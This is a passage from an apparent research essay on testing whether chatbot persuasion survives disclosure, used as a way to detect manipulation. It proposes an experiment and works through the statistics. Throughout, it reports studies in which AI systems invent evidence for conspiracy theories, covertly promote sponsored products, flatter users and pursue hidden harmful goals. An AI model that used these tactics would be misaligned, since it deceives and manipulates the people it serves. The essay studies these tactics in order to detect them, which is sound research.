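### Conspiracy theories and a second AI

Disclosure after the fact worked far better in an experiment that also gave people evidence against what they had heard. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and was allowed to invent evidence.

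In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. Everyone who had heard the case for the theory then read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Next, they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of their earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second study, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points after the model argued for the theory and ended 3.2 points below its starting level after the correction.

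As surviving shares, these results are about −0.4 and −0.3. But people rated their belief again only after both the written notice and the rebuttal, so we can't tell what the notice alone would have done. The second conversation was also a new attempt at persuasion. An AI that argued against a theory from the outset reduced belief by about 12 points, which may help explain why people who heard the case against it last ended up more sceptical than they began. Some may also have felt they ought to report less belief because they had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims.

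A fourth study, with newer models and 1,272 people, gave the corrective conversation to both groups. The conversation reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. A test for manipulation should ideally also remove the effects of deceit and leave those of honest argument. The corrective conversation could do this because the second AI fact-checked the original claims. It would have worked in much the same way if a sincere but badly informed friend had made them.

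### Revealing the tactic or rebutting the claim

Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his tap water is unsafe by telling him that three of his neighbours fell ill last month. Someone could then reveal the tactic, by telling him that a bottled-water company runs the chatbot and chose this fact to frighten him, or rebut the claim, by telling him that all three had flu. Only a change of mind after learning about the company bears on whether the influence could survive disclosure, because it shows that his belief depended on not knowing who was trying to persuade him or why. If he changes his mind only after the rebuttal, his evidence was weak, whoever gave it to him.

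When the tactic is a lie, revealing it can also remove the evidence for the belief, as when people are told that a chatbot invented a particular document. The written notice in the conspiracy experiments didn't identify the invented claims, so people who read only the notice would have known that some of what they had heard might be false, but not which parts.

A chatbot can also mislead people with accurate claims, which leaves a rebuttal fewer falsehoods to correct. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it still produced 64% of the effect it had without that instruction, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. The book-selling chatbot likewise relied more on faint praise than on falsehoods. To undo this kind of influence,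 people need the missing context, or at least to know that the chatbot left it out.

Even an outright retraction can leave people partly believing a claim. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) describes an experiment in which people read about a supposed study and two case histories suggesting that firefighters who take risks do better at their jobs. The researchers then said they had made up the study and the case histories, and tested two ways of reducing the belief that remained. Counter-speech gave arguments against the specific claims, and awareness training explained that beliefs tend to outlast the evidence for them. Both reduced the belief, and according to *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), they worked better than an earlier technique in which people thought up explanations for both possibilities before reading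 the misinformation.

The success of awareness training suggests that people can sometimes revise a belief without hearing the opposing case, if they know they need to reconsider it. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* (2024) cites research in which explaining misleading techniques worked equally well before and after the misinformation. Factual corrections failed when later misinformation cancelled them out.

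These results make telling people about a chatbot's tactics after a conversation look more promising than the failed autocomplete debriefing suggests. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people also re-evaluated the chatbot's advice after learning its hidden goal, but people can think less of advice and still hold the belief behind it.

### Whether the reversal lasts

Researchers routinely debrief people after exposing them to false information, often assuming that this undoes the harm. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) notes that there is little evidence about whether it does. In one encouraging study, *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and false memories about the stories had declined, and small effects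 on people's health-related plans had disappeared.

A reversal can also fade. In the sleeper effect, people hear a persuasive message and then a reason to distrust it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) explains that the message can later regain its influence because people no longer connect it with that reason. Someone who rejects a conspiracy theory right after a debriefing might half-believe it again two months later, and a study that asked only once, immediately after the reveal, would miss this. By contrast, a person who has traded a book for a dollar has made a lasting decision, even if she later forgets why.

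### Is keeping a choice better evidence than a lasting effect?

Asking people whether they would keep or reverse a choice has an advantage over measuring the share of the effect that survives disclosure, because people judge their own decision once they know how it came about. If the Princeton researchers had looked only at the group with labels, they would have known that most of the chatbot's effect remained, but not whether people were content with their books.

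Asking people whether they would keep or reverse a choice tests whether they accept the result, but they can accept it and still object to how they were influenced. A man whose chatbot used guilt to make him visit his mother may be glad he went and still want the chatbot to stop using guilt. A woman might give up a book she would have enjoyed because she is angry at the company that promoted it. A researcher who asked only whether they would keep or reverse their choices would wrongly conclude that the man endorsed the manipulation and that the woman had chosen badly.

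People may also be unable to judge the influence independently after it is revealed. If a chatbot has persuaded someone that the authorities cover up the truth, he may take a debriefing as part of the cover-up. If it has mentioned only the advantages of a loan, a borrower who learns that the lender paid for the recommendation still won't know about the fees. She may keep the loan for the same one-sided reasons she chose it.

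Reversals after disclosure are more informative than decisions to keep a choice. Suppose borrowers choose a loan that a chatbot recommended, then learn that the lender paid for the recommendation. They can switch free of charge to the loan they were considering before. A comparison group chooses the same loan without the chatbot, learns that the lender pays for promotion, and can also switch. If 40% of the chatbot group switch and 10% of the comparison group do, many of the extra switchers probably did not endorse the influence, although some may just be punishing the lender. If 10% of each group switch, the chatbot may have given good advice, or the borrowers may still not know what it left out.

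## Does survival under disclosure track the difference between persuasion and manipulation?

Survival under disclosure doesn't reliably distinguish persuasion from manipulation. In recent experiments, disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot that argued from mostly accurate facts, but removed only about a seventh of the effect of one that steered people away from books merely because the books weren't sponsored. People often have good reason to give an argument less weight once they know who is making it, and they often can't resist an influence even when they know about it. The share of an effect that survives disclosure is still worth measuring, because a low share can show that the influence depended on something people didn't know.

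### The case for the criterion

One alternative is to ask people to rate a chatbot, but a developer who relies on their ratings may choose a version that misleads people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, after an AI with permission to lie had argued for or against a conspiracy theory. In their first study, 26.5% of the AI's checkable claims were plainly false when it promoted the theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against it. Yet people rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and found it more informative and more collaborative. They saw no difference in bias.

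A disclosure experiment relies on what people do once they know how a message is being used to influence them. Suppose a gym's chatbot tells customers that only two places remain at the current price, and this doubles the number who join. If the number falls back to normal once customers learn that the chatbot says this to everybody, the message worked only because they believed something false. The gym can't claim that the extra customers joined because the price was good, since the price hasn't changed.

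The criterion also avoids disputes about what a machine intends. If a model learned to flatter users during training, an investigator might find no motive behind the flattery. She could still tell users about it and see whether they kept taking the model's advice. But she can only disclose an influence that someone has already noticed.

The criterion works well on the harmful adviser from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which lost nearly four fifths of its effect when an on-screen display revealed its tactics and goals. People who saw the display also trusted the adviser's intentions less than people who didn't (3.51 versus 5.02 out of 7). The two groups differed more in how ethical they rated the adviser than in how capable they rated it. Those who saw the display seem to have concluded, correctly, that the adviser was dishonest rather than incompetent.

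### A case for every combination

If the criterion worked, legitimate influences would keep their effect after disclosure and illegitimate ones would lose it. The table sorts four chatbots by whether their influence looks legitimate on other grounds and whether at least two thirds of that influence survived disclosure. The cut-off is arbitrary, but any value between 0.51 and 0.83 would put the chatbots in the same cells.

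| | Most of the effect survives | Much of the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Apparently legitimate** | An AI argues against a conspiracy theory with evidence, after people learn that it will try to change their minds (0.83) | A chatbot argues for a policy with mostly accurate facts (0.50) |
| **Apparently not legitimate** | A chatbot promotes sponsored books and runs down the others (0.85) | An adviser steers people towards harmful ideas with flattery and pressure (0.22) |

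The criterion gives the right answer in the top left and bottom right cells and the wrong answer in the other two.

The political chatbot is in the top row because nearly all its claims were accurate. This placement is disputable because the chatbot was also instructed to hide its aim, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. If the chatbot belongs in the bottom row instead, an older case can replace it in the top row. In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo found that a strong argument for a new exam became much less persuasive when students learned that the argument had been designed to persuade them.

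The case against the bookselling chatbot is stronger. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot could praise a novel to one reader and criticize it to the next, and differences in how it treated sponsored and unsponsored books could not reflect a view about which were better. Without labels, it added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to those of sponsored ones. It also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book.

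The next table gives the shares for three of the chatbots. The ranges are based on the 95% confidence interval for the reduction and don't include uncertainty in the undisclosed effect, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Influence | Undisclosed | Disclosed | Assumption about no influence | Surviving share | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political chatbot | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | Opinions would not have moved | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.65 |
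| Harmful adviser | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | Beliefs would not have moved | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 |
| Sponsored books | 61.2% | 55.5% | 22.4% would have chosen a sponsored book, as on the search page | 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.03 |

The surviving share for the books is (55.5 − 22.4) / (61.2 − 22.4), or 0.85, when the baseline is an ordinary search page, as it is here. It was 0.83 when the baseline was a chatbot that listed sponsored books first without promoting them. The share for the conspiracy theories is 0.83 but could be as low as 0.44, so the top left cell is the least certain.

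These shares are not strictly comparable, mainly because the notices disclosed different things. The book labels showed readers which titles had sponsors, while the notice about the harmful adviser described its tactics and hidden goal. If the labels had also disclosed that the chatbot would find fault with every other book, many more readers might have resisted. The timing also differed, since the adviser's users saw their notice only after three replies.

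The outcome measures differ too. Opinions on a 100-point scale can move by any amount, but a reader either picks the sponsored book or doesn't. Suppose the chatbot makes a reader like the sponsored novel much more than its nearest rival, and the label then halves that advantage. She still picks the sponsored novel, so the label seems to have had no effect. If the researchers had asked her how much she wanted to read each book, they might have found a surviving share of 0.5.

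Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, may be another illegitimate influence that survives disclosure. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about the harm this does to relationships.

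Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But the warnings did not make people detectably less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to make amends. People also felt just as understood and cared for as before, and that feeling may be how the flattery works. A man who has quarrelled with his sister can know that the chatbot sides with everyone and still feel better about what he said to her.

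The experiment had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so we can't calculate what share of the flattery's effect survived the warnings. The results also don't rule out a useful reduction. The confidence intervals allow the warnings to have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided that 0.15 was the smallest difference that would matter. If the flattery had raised that belief by 0.4, the warnings could have removed as much as half of its effect.

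### Why an honest argument should lose some of its effect

The case in the top right cell of the first table is the most serious problem for the criterion, because even a perfectly rational listener would respond less to an honest argument after learning that it came from an advocate. A small calculation shows the size of this drop.

Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed bus scheme is good. A chatbot presents her with strong evidence for the scheme. An impartial chatbot would report such evidence with probability 0.7 if the scheme is good and 0.3 if it is bad, since even a bad scheme can have an encouraging trial. A chatbot acting as an advocate would search harder and leave out whatever didn't help, so it would report strong evidence with probability 0.9 if the scheme is good and 0.7 if it is bad.

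Nadia doesn't know who runs the chatbot, but thinks it is 80% likely to be impartial. She therefore averages over the two possibilities:

chance of this evidence if the scheme is good = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74

chance of this evidence if the scheme is bad = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

Because she started at 50%, her new estimate under Bayes' rule is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.38), or 66.1%, a rise of 16.1 points. If she had read a notice that the chatbot was an advocate, her estimate would have been 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56.25%, a rise of 6.25 points. The surviving share is 6.25/16.1, or 0.39.

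Everything the chatbot told her could be true and relevant, and she has reasoned correctly both times. Her share is still lower than the 0.5 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found for their political chatbot. The people in their experiment may just have made a sensible allowance for one-sided evidence, without spotting any trick.

Another result from that experiment fits this explanation. The notice's effect on people who already opposed the policy was not detectably different from its effect on others, although opponents argued back more in general. If people had been using the notice as an excuse to dismiss views they disliked, it should have affected opponents more than supporters.

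A defender of the criterion could answer that Nadia did mistake an advocate for a source that was probably impartial. Nearly 10 of her 16.1 points depended on that mistake. If the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its aim, she could fairly say that the campaign had deceived her, even though the argument was honest. But suppose the campaign had put its name at the top of the page and she hadn't looked. The loss under disclosure would be the same, and nobody would have deceived her. The loss measures how much she relied on a wrong idea of the source, but not whether anyone is to blame for it.

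The surviving share also depends on how suspicious she already was. If she had thought the chatbot only 20% likely to be impartial, the same evidence would have moved her 8.1 points without a notice, and the surviving share would have been 0.77 instead of 0.39. So surviving shares may rise as people get used to chatbots that campaign and sell things, even if the chatbots become no more honest.

The same reasoning makes the result for the sponsored books look worse. Chance decided which books had sponsors, so the chatbot was as likely to praise a dull book as a good one. Its praise was therefore no evidence of quality, and a reader who understood this would have ignored it. She might still have learned from the longer descriptions that a book was set in Lisbon or had a detective in it, so the share of the effect that survived disclosure need not have been zero, but it should have been far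 below 0.85. For the political chatbot, careful listeners might be expected to keep roughly half of the effect, as they did. Yet the criterion would count the political chatbot as manipulative and the bookselling chatbot as not.

### Three possible repairs

One way to improve the test is to compare an honest technique with a dishonest one under the same notice. People should discount both somewhat because they come from an advocate, so any extra loss for the dishonest technique would need another explanation. Suppose accurate statistics move people 10 points without a notice and 6 with it, while an invented deadline moves them 10 points without it and 2 with it. The surviving shares of the effect are 0.6 and 0.2, and the gap of 0.4 is better evidence against the deadline than the 0.2 alone.

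Orchinik and Rand came closest to this design, because they tested the same general warning against both facts and emotional appeals. They found no sign that the percentage reduction varied by type of appeal or by topic. But their test for variation covered 32 estimates from two experiments, and only two of those estimates separated facts from emotion, so it was a poor test of that difference.

Even a direct comparison would have had two weaknesses. An emotional appeal isn't always dishonest, because a story about a family who can't find a home may be true and relevant to housing policy. The same notice can also be better suited to countering one technique than another. The warning was that models may present information selectively, which is a good reason to doubt a statistic but does little to weaken the emotional effect of a sad story. So if both lost half of their effect, the researchers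 couldn't conclude that the techniques were equally honest.

Other experiments have no such comparison. Carrella and colleagues put their warning about microtargeting only on ads that matched a person's personality, so we don't know whether the warning would also have made ordinary ads seem less persuasive. In the experiment with the harmful adviser, every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot. An honest adviser might also lose influence if a notice in the middle of the screen said it could be manipulative.

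Another repair is to count only the loss that exceeds a rational listener's discount, but nobody knows the probabilities that determine the discount. In Nadia's case, the advocate would report strong evidence for a bad scheme with probability 0.7. If that figure were 0.5, perhaps because the campaign had fewer researchers or was more scrupulous, she would move 18.5 points without the notice and 14.3 with it, and the rational share would be 0.77. A measured share of 0.5 would then look like too large a loss, but with the original figure it would look like too small a loss. Researchers could avoid guessing by measuring how much an honest argument on the same subject loses, but that is the same as the first repair.

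Under this repair, a high share can also be a bad result. If the right share for a message is 0.39, a share of 0.9 is a warning sign, because people are giving the message more weight than they should.

The most modest repair treats a large loss of effect under disclosure as a reason to investigate, but does not clear an influence of manipulation just because its effect survives. Kant used publicity in much this way, to detect injustice but not to certify justice. This version would handle the sponsored books, the flattery and the biased autocomplete better than the original criterion, because it would not clear any of them.

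A disclosure test helps identify manipulative systems only if they fail it more often than honest ones do. Suppose a regulator tests 100 chatbots, 20 of which manipulate people, and investigates those that lose most of their effect under disclosure. If half of the manipulative chatbots and half of the honest ones fail, she will investigate 50 and find that 10 of them, or 20%, are manipulative, the same rate as if she had picked chatbots at random. If 15 of the manipulative ones and 20 of the honest ones fail, she will find 15 among 35, or 43%, and the test will have saved her some work. Nobody has measured either failure rate, and neither can be estimated from a few chatbots chosen to fill a table.

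A failed test can still guide an investigation. Once the regulator knows that people changed their minds when they learned of a sponsor, she can ask who kept the sponsor from them and why. She can also read the transcripts to see whether the argument was any good. Her answers, rather than the test result, would determine whether the chatbot had manipulated anyone.

### Checking the test against accuracy

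To measure those failure rates, researchers need a way to identify manipulative chatbots that doesn't depend on the disclosure test. If they call a chatbot manipulative because disclosure weakened its influence, the test will be right by definition. The rows of the first table use criteria independent of disclosure: whether the claims were accurate, whether the system had a harmful hidden goal, and whether its recommendations were related to merit. Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure on a large scale.

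Survival under disclosure also captures something that the amount of persuasion misses. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. They used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Of these claims, 81% were accurate.

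Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points with these instructions, compared with 8.3 when told just to be as persuasive as possible. But the same instructions made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

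When told to use information, GPT-4o also made over 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A conversation therefore contained roughly 10 inaccurate claims, compared with about two under the other instructions. An evaluator who measured only opinion change would have scored this as an improvement.

Training for persuasion also sometimes made models less accurate. When the researchers had a second model pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive, open-source models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with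 16% on average.

However, the false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Across all the experiments, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and there was no sign that inaccurate claims added anything beyond that. The models may have run out of reliable facts as they made more claims. Measuring accuracy can therefore show that a chatbot misinformed people without showing that the misinformation changed their minds.

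A notice about persuasive intent would probably be a poor way to detect this problem. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's newer model was nearly always accurate when given the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their notice quoted those instructions, so it could have appeared unchanged above the less accurate GPT-4o's messages. Readers would have known that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them with facts, but not that more than a third of its factual claims were wrong. The surviving share might well have been 0.5 for both models. Nobody has run that comparison, although it would directly test whether the share tracks honesty.

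Costello and colleagues restricted the AI to accurate claims rather than testing disclosure. Without the restriction, the AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. With the restriction, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. Dividing the restricted effect by the unrestricted one, much as we do for disclosure, gives a surviving fraction of 0.38 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.85 when it argued against it.

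The disclosure criterion was supposed to provide this kind of separation. Part of the separation arose because the truthful AI sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to promote. The truth was also unusually clear in this comparison, since the researchers' fact-checking rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false. An AI that has to be truthful will struggle to argue that the moon landing was a hoax, but it will have little trouble arguing for or against a higher minimum wage, because there are true and relevant things to say on both sides.

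Accuracy is also an incomplete standard for manipulation. People can sincerely pass on falsehoods, and they can manipulate others without saying anything untrue, as the lonely father might. The truthful AI could mislead people by leaving out context. To judge such cases, researchers would need something closer to Tarsney's comparison with people who have had ample time to study the evidence.

Researchers could still use accuracy to calibrate a disclosure test. They would measure the share of the persuasive effect that survives disclosure in many conversations where they know how truthful the chatbot was, and see whether less truthful chatbots lose more of their effect. If so, researchers might trust the test on questions that fact-checking can't settle. But this assumes that disclosure works the same way on both kinds of question, and Orchinik and Rand caution that their political results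 may not carry over to factual beliefs.

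## How should an AI dialogue experiment be designed to make the test informative?

The most direct way to fix the disclosure test is to compare an honest technique with a manipulative one under the same notice. Existing studies include nearly all the parts of this experiment, but none combines them.

### Two chatbots, one conclusion

Suppose two chatbots argue for a proposal to open a surgical centre that would shorten hospital waiting times. Both begin with the same short description of the plan. One then gives accurate evidence, such as current waiting times and results from similar centres. The other makes people feel guilty, for example by asking a woman who has doubts how she would explain them to a man who has waited fourteen months for a new hip.

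The researchers need a definition of the tactic that a coder can apply. If the tactic is guilt, the definition could be any sentence that blames the participant for suffering that her opinion doesn't cause. Guilt suits this experiment better than an invented deadline, because a notice that the deadline is false would remove evidence as well as disclose the tactic.

The model Akbulut and colleagues tested sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to, so instructions alone won't keep the two techniques apart, and the researchers should count guilt appeals in both sets of transcripts. They could also have the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. That chatbot dropped a tactic after three uses and backed off when people resisted. Copying those rules would leave too much of this conversation without guilt appeals.

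Models may also refuse to argue as instructed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their model refused to argue for a flat tax in 5 of 10 trial runs, until they reworded the policy. A model may refuse more often when told to use guilt than when told to cite evidence, so pilot tests should check for refusals under both instructions.

### Four notices and two unrelated chats

Everyone learns that they are talking with an AI. The researchers then randomly assign people who talk with either chatbot to one of four conditions:

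- no further notice
- a neutral notice about how the chat window works
- an intent notice, which says that the chatbot will try to make them support the surgical centre
- an intent notice that also names the technique

The three notices have the same length and layout, and stay on screen for the same minimum time. If the intent notice reduces persuasion more than the neutral one does, the interruption and extra reading can't be the reason. Comparing the neutral notice with no notice shows whether an interruption matters. Adding the technique to the intent notice shows whether knowing the chatbot's technique helps people who already know its goal, a question the DISARM experiment left open.

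The main comparison should use the intent notice, because its wording is the same for both chatbots. A notice that names the technique has to mention either selected facts or guilt, and guilt sounds worse. Neither chatbot should be told to hide its aim, since concealment is a separate reason for distrust.

Two more groups talk with an AI about something unrelated, such as gardening. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral conversation of this kind as its control. One group sees the neutral notice, which shows how far opinions drift when people just answer the same questions twice. The other group sees the intent notice and learns that the conversation about the surgical centre comes next. The researchers ask for this group's opinions while people still expect that conversation, to see whether the notice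 alone changes opinions. The conversation then takes place, so the notice was true.

### Comparing the drops

The table gives invented results for average support out of 100.

| | Neutral notice | Intent notice | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate evidence | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| Guilt | 62 | 52 | 10 |
| Unrelated chat | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The quantity of interest is how much more disclosure removes from guilt than from evidence:

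difference in drops = (62 − 52) − (62 − 56) = 4 points

The unrelated chats don't appear in this formula. If the notice by itself had lowered everyone's support by 2 points, both drops would have grown by 2 and the difference would still be 4. The main result therefore needs only four groups. The unrelated chats let the researchers confirm that both techniques worked and calculate surviving shares.

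The shares in this example are 0.5 for evidence and about 0.17 for guilt. Shares are easy to understand but can be unstable, because they divide by an estimated effect. Suppose guilt truly raises support by 2 points without disclosure and by 1 point with it, a share of 0.5. If the estimate without disclosure is 1.5 points too low by chance, the share becomes 1/0.5, or 2. If it is 1.5 points too high, the share becomes 1/3.5, or 0.29. In both cases, the estimated drop is off by only 1.5 points. With a larger effect of 12 points, half of which survives disclosure, the same errors would move the share only to 0.57 or 0.44.

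Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that if the denominator is not significantly different from zero, a correct confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded and may not exclude any value. Methods that always produce a finite interval can be badly wrong in such cases. The standard solution, Fieller's method, gives a wide or unbounded interval when one is warranted.

This matters a lot for the warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested. If we divide their 2.1-point reduction by the very uncertain 8.4-point average change, and treat the two as independent, Fieller's method gives a range of 7% to more than 400% for the portion removed. Orchinik and Rand instead pooled percentages that rely on an approximation, which Franz says works well only when the denominator is far enough from zero.

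Comparing drops in points can mislead when one chatbot persuades more than the other before disclosure. Suppose guilt raises support by 5 points and disclosure removes all of it, while the effect of evidence drops from 12 points to 6. The difference in drops is then −1, which makes guilt look slightly more robust than evidence even though none of its effect survived. This could easily happen, since chatbots that avoid facts tend to persuade less. The researchers should adjust the two chatbots in pilot tests until they move opinion by similar amounts, and report each drop both in points and as a share of the original effect.

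### How small a loss counts as survival?

A drop that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove survival. The researchers have to choose the largest loss they would still call survival and show that the real loss is smaller.

Drug regulators face the same problem when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. The larger one, M1, is the old drug's entire effect. Ruling out a loss of that size shows only that the new drug has some effect. The smaller one, M2, is the largest loss of effect that doctors would tolerate, and the company must set it before the trial.

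In the chatbot experiment, the undisclosed influence plays the role of the old drug and the disclosed influence that of the new one. If the undisclosed effect is 12 points, M1 is 12. If the researchers decide that at least two thirds of the effect must remain, M2 is 4 points, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop must lie below 4. With 900 people in each group, that interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the estimate. The effect would then count as surviving disclosure if the observed drop were 2 points, but not if it were 3, because the true drop could be 4.7 even though three quarters of the effect seems to remain.

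The FDA also warns that a trial is uninformative if the old drug didn't work in it. Most such trials have no placebo group, so companies must rely on earlier studies to argue that the old drug worked. The chatbot researchers can check directly whether guilt moved opinion by using the unrelated chats as a comparison. If it didn't, a tiny drop under disclosure is no evidence that the effect survived.

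Setting the margin as a fraction of the effect is also safer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's margin of 3.7 points was 29% of the 12.6 points by which their chatbot moved people. If the chatbot had moved them only 5 points, the same margin would have allowed a loss of 74% of the effect.

Researchers still have to justify the fraction. *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, notes that theories rarely specify which effects are too small to matter, so researchers often derive the margin from the sample they can afford. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a better basis from back-pain research, where patients say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, once their score changes by 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Researchers could ask people whether their opinion of the surgical centre has changed, and find the smallest shift on the 100-point scale that most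 of them notice. But shifts too small to notice can decide a close referendum, so an assessor concerned about elections would want a stricter margin.

### How many people?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's planning figures make it possible to estimate the sample. They expected opinions to have a standard deviation of 24.5 points, and people's starting opinions to explain 45% of the variance. Adjusting for those starting opinions leaves a residual standard deviation of

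24.5 × √(1 − 0.45) ≈ 18.2 points

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference in drops of 3.4 points, half of the 6.8-point drop that the full disclosure card caused. The difference combines four group averages, each with its own random error, so with *n* people per group its standard error is 2 × 18.2/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

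*n* = (2.8 × 2 × 18.2 / 3.4)² ≈ 900 per group

or 3,600 people in the four main groups. Detecting the 6.8-point drop itself would take only about 112 per group. The requirement is eight times as large because the target is half the size, which quadruples the sample, and because comparing two drops doubles the random variance.

The estimate is slightly low. The residual standard deviation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data was 19.39, which raises the required sample to about 1,020 people per group. Without a measure of people's starting opinions, the required sample would be about 1,630 per group.

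The full design has ten groups, six of which see a neutral, intent or tactic notice before a persuasive conversation. With 900 people in each of those six and 450 in each of the other four, the total is 7,200. Paying them DISARM's rate of $14 an hour for half-hour sessions would cost about $50,000. A study of this size is feasible, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) recruited 19,145 people for the two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

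### What could distort the result

Some people won't read the notice. A fifth of those who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full card couldn't recall its disclosure. If the true difference in drops is 3.4 points among people who take in the notice, but a fifth of participants don't, the average difference falls to about 2.7 points and the study needs roughly 1,430 people per group. In two of their studies, Carrella and colleagues took the sensible precaution of asking a question about the instructions and showing them again to anyone who got it wrong.

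People who fail a recall question at the end should stay in the analysis. Those who remember an intent notice may be more attentive or more suspicious than average, so the groups would no longer be comparable if the others were excluded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept everyone, then divided the average drop by the difference in recall between the groups. This estimates the effect on people who took in the disclosure, if the disclosure had no effect on everyone else.

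People may also try to please the researchers. Someone who reads that a chatbot will try to persuade her may guess that she is supposed to resist. Because the intent notice is the same for both techniques, this should add about equally to both drops and cancel out when they are compared, unless the guilt technique makes the purpose of the study more obvious. The researchers could check for this effect by telling some participants that they expect the notice to work and others that they expect it not to. If answers follow the stated expectation, the difference between the two groups gives a rough estimate of how much the wish to please can change them.

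A notice can accuse the chatbot, as when DISARM called it manipulative. A fairer notice would say that the chatbot "will ask you to think about how patients feel" and let people judge that for themselves. People may still react to the description instead of recognising the tactic. To test for this, an extra group could talk with the evidence chatbot after reading that it might use guilt. If the evidence chatbot then loses as much persuasive effect as the guilt chatbot does, the description is probably responsible.

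The chatbot may also change its behaviour, because a participant can mention the notice and the model can respond to it, even if its server has no record of which notice she saw. Fixing the number of turns would stop people who argue back from receiving more arguments than others. The transcripts also need checking, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found five conversations in which the model declined to persuade and one in which it revealed its assigned strategy.

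Drop-out can bias the comparison if the notice drives away the people who would have resisted most. In Orchinik and Rand's second study, 7.9% of people assigned to no warning dropped out, compared with 11.6% of those assigned to the specific warning, although this difference could be due to chance. Suppose the intent notice makes an extra 4 people in every 100 leave, and those people would have moved 10 points away from the proposal. If those who stay move 6 points towards it, the average for everyone would have been 5.4 points. This 0.6-point error is small compared with a 6.8-point drop, but it is nearly a fifth of a 3.4-point difference. It would matter if guilt drove away more people than evidence did. Asking people for their opinion as they leave would recover some of the missing answers.

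People may learn to ignore a notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind, just as they learn to ignore cookie banners. To test this, half of the participants could have five ordinary conversations under the same intent notice over two weeks before the persuasive one. If the notice reduces persuasion much less in this group, a single session overstates how much a permanent notice would protect people.

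Finally, the tactic notice is accurate only because the researchers chose the tactic. With a chatbot already on the market, they would have to identify the tactic in each reply, which the DISARM team found difficult to agree on. Better definitions might help. When three people sorted users' messages for the same team by how the users responded to the chatbot, their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. They had first refined their categories together on 30 conversations. Assessors should reach similar agreement on tactics before testing notices that name them.

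### Measuring more than opinion

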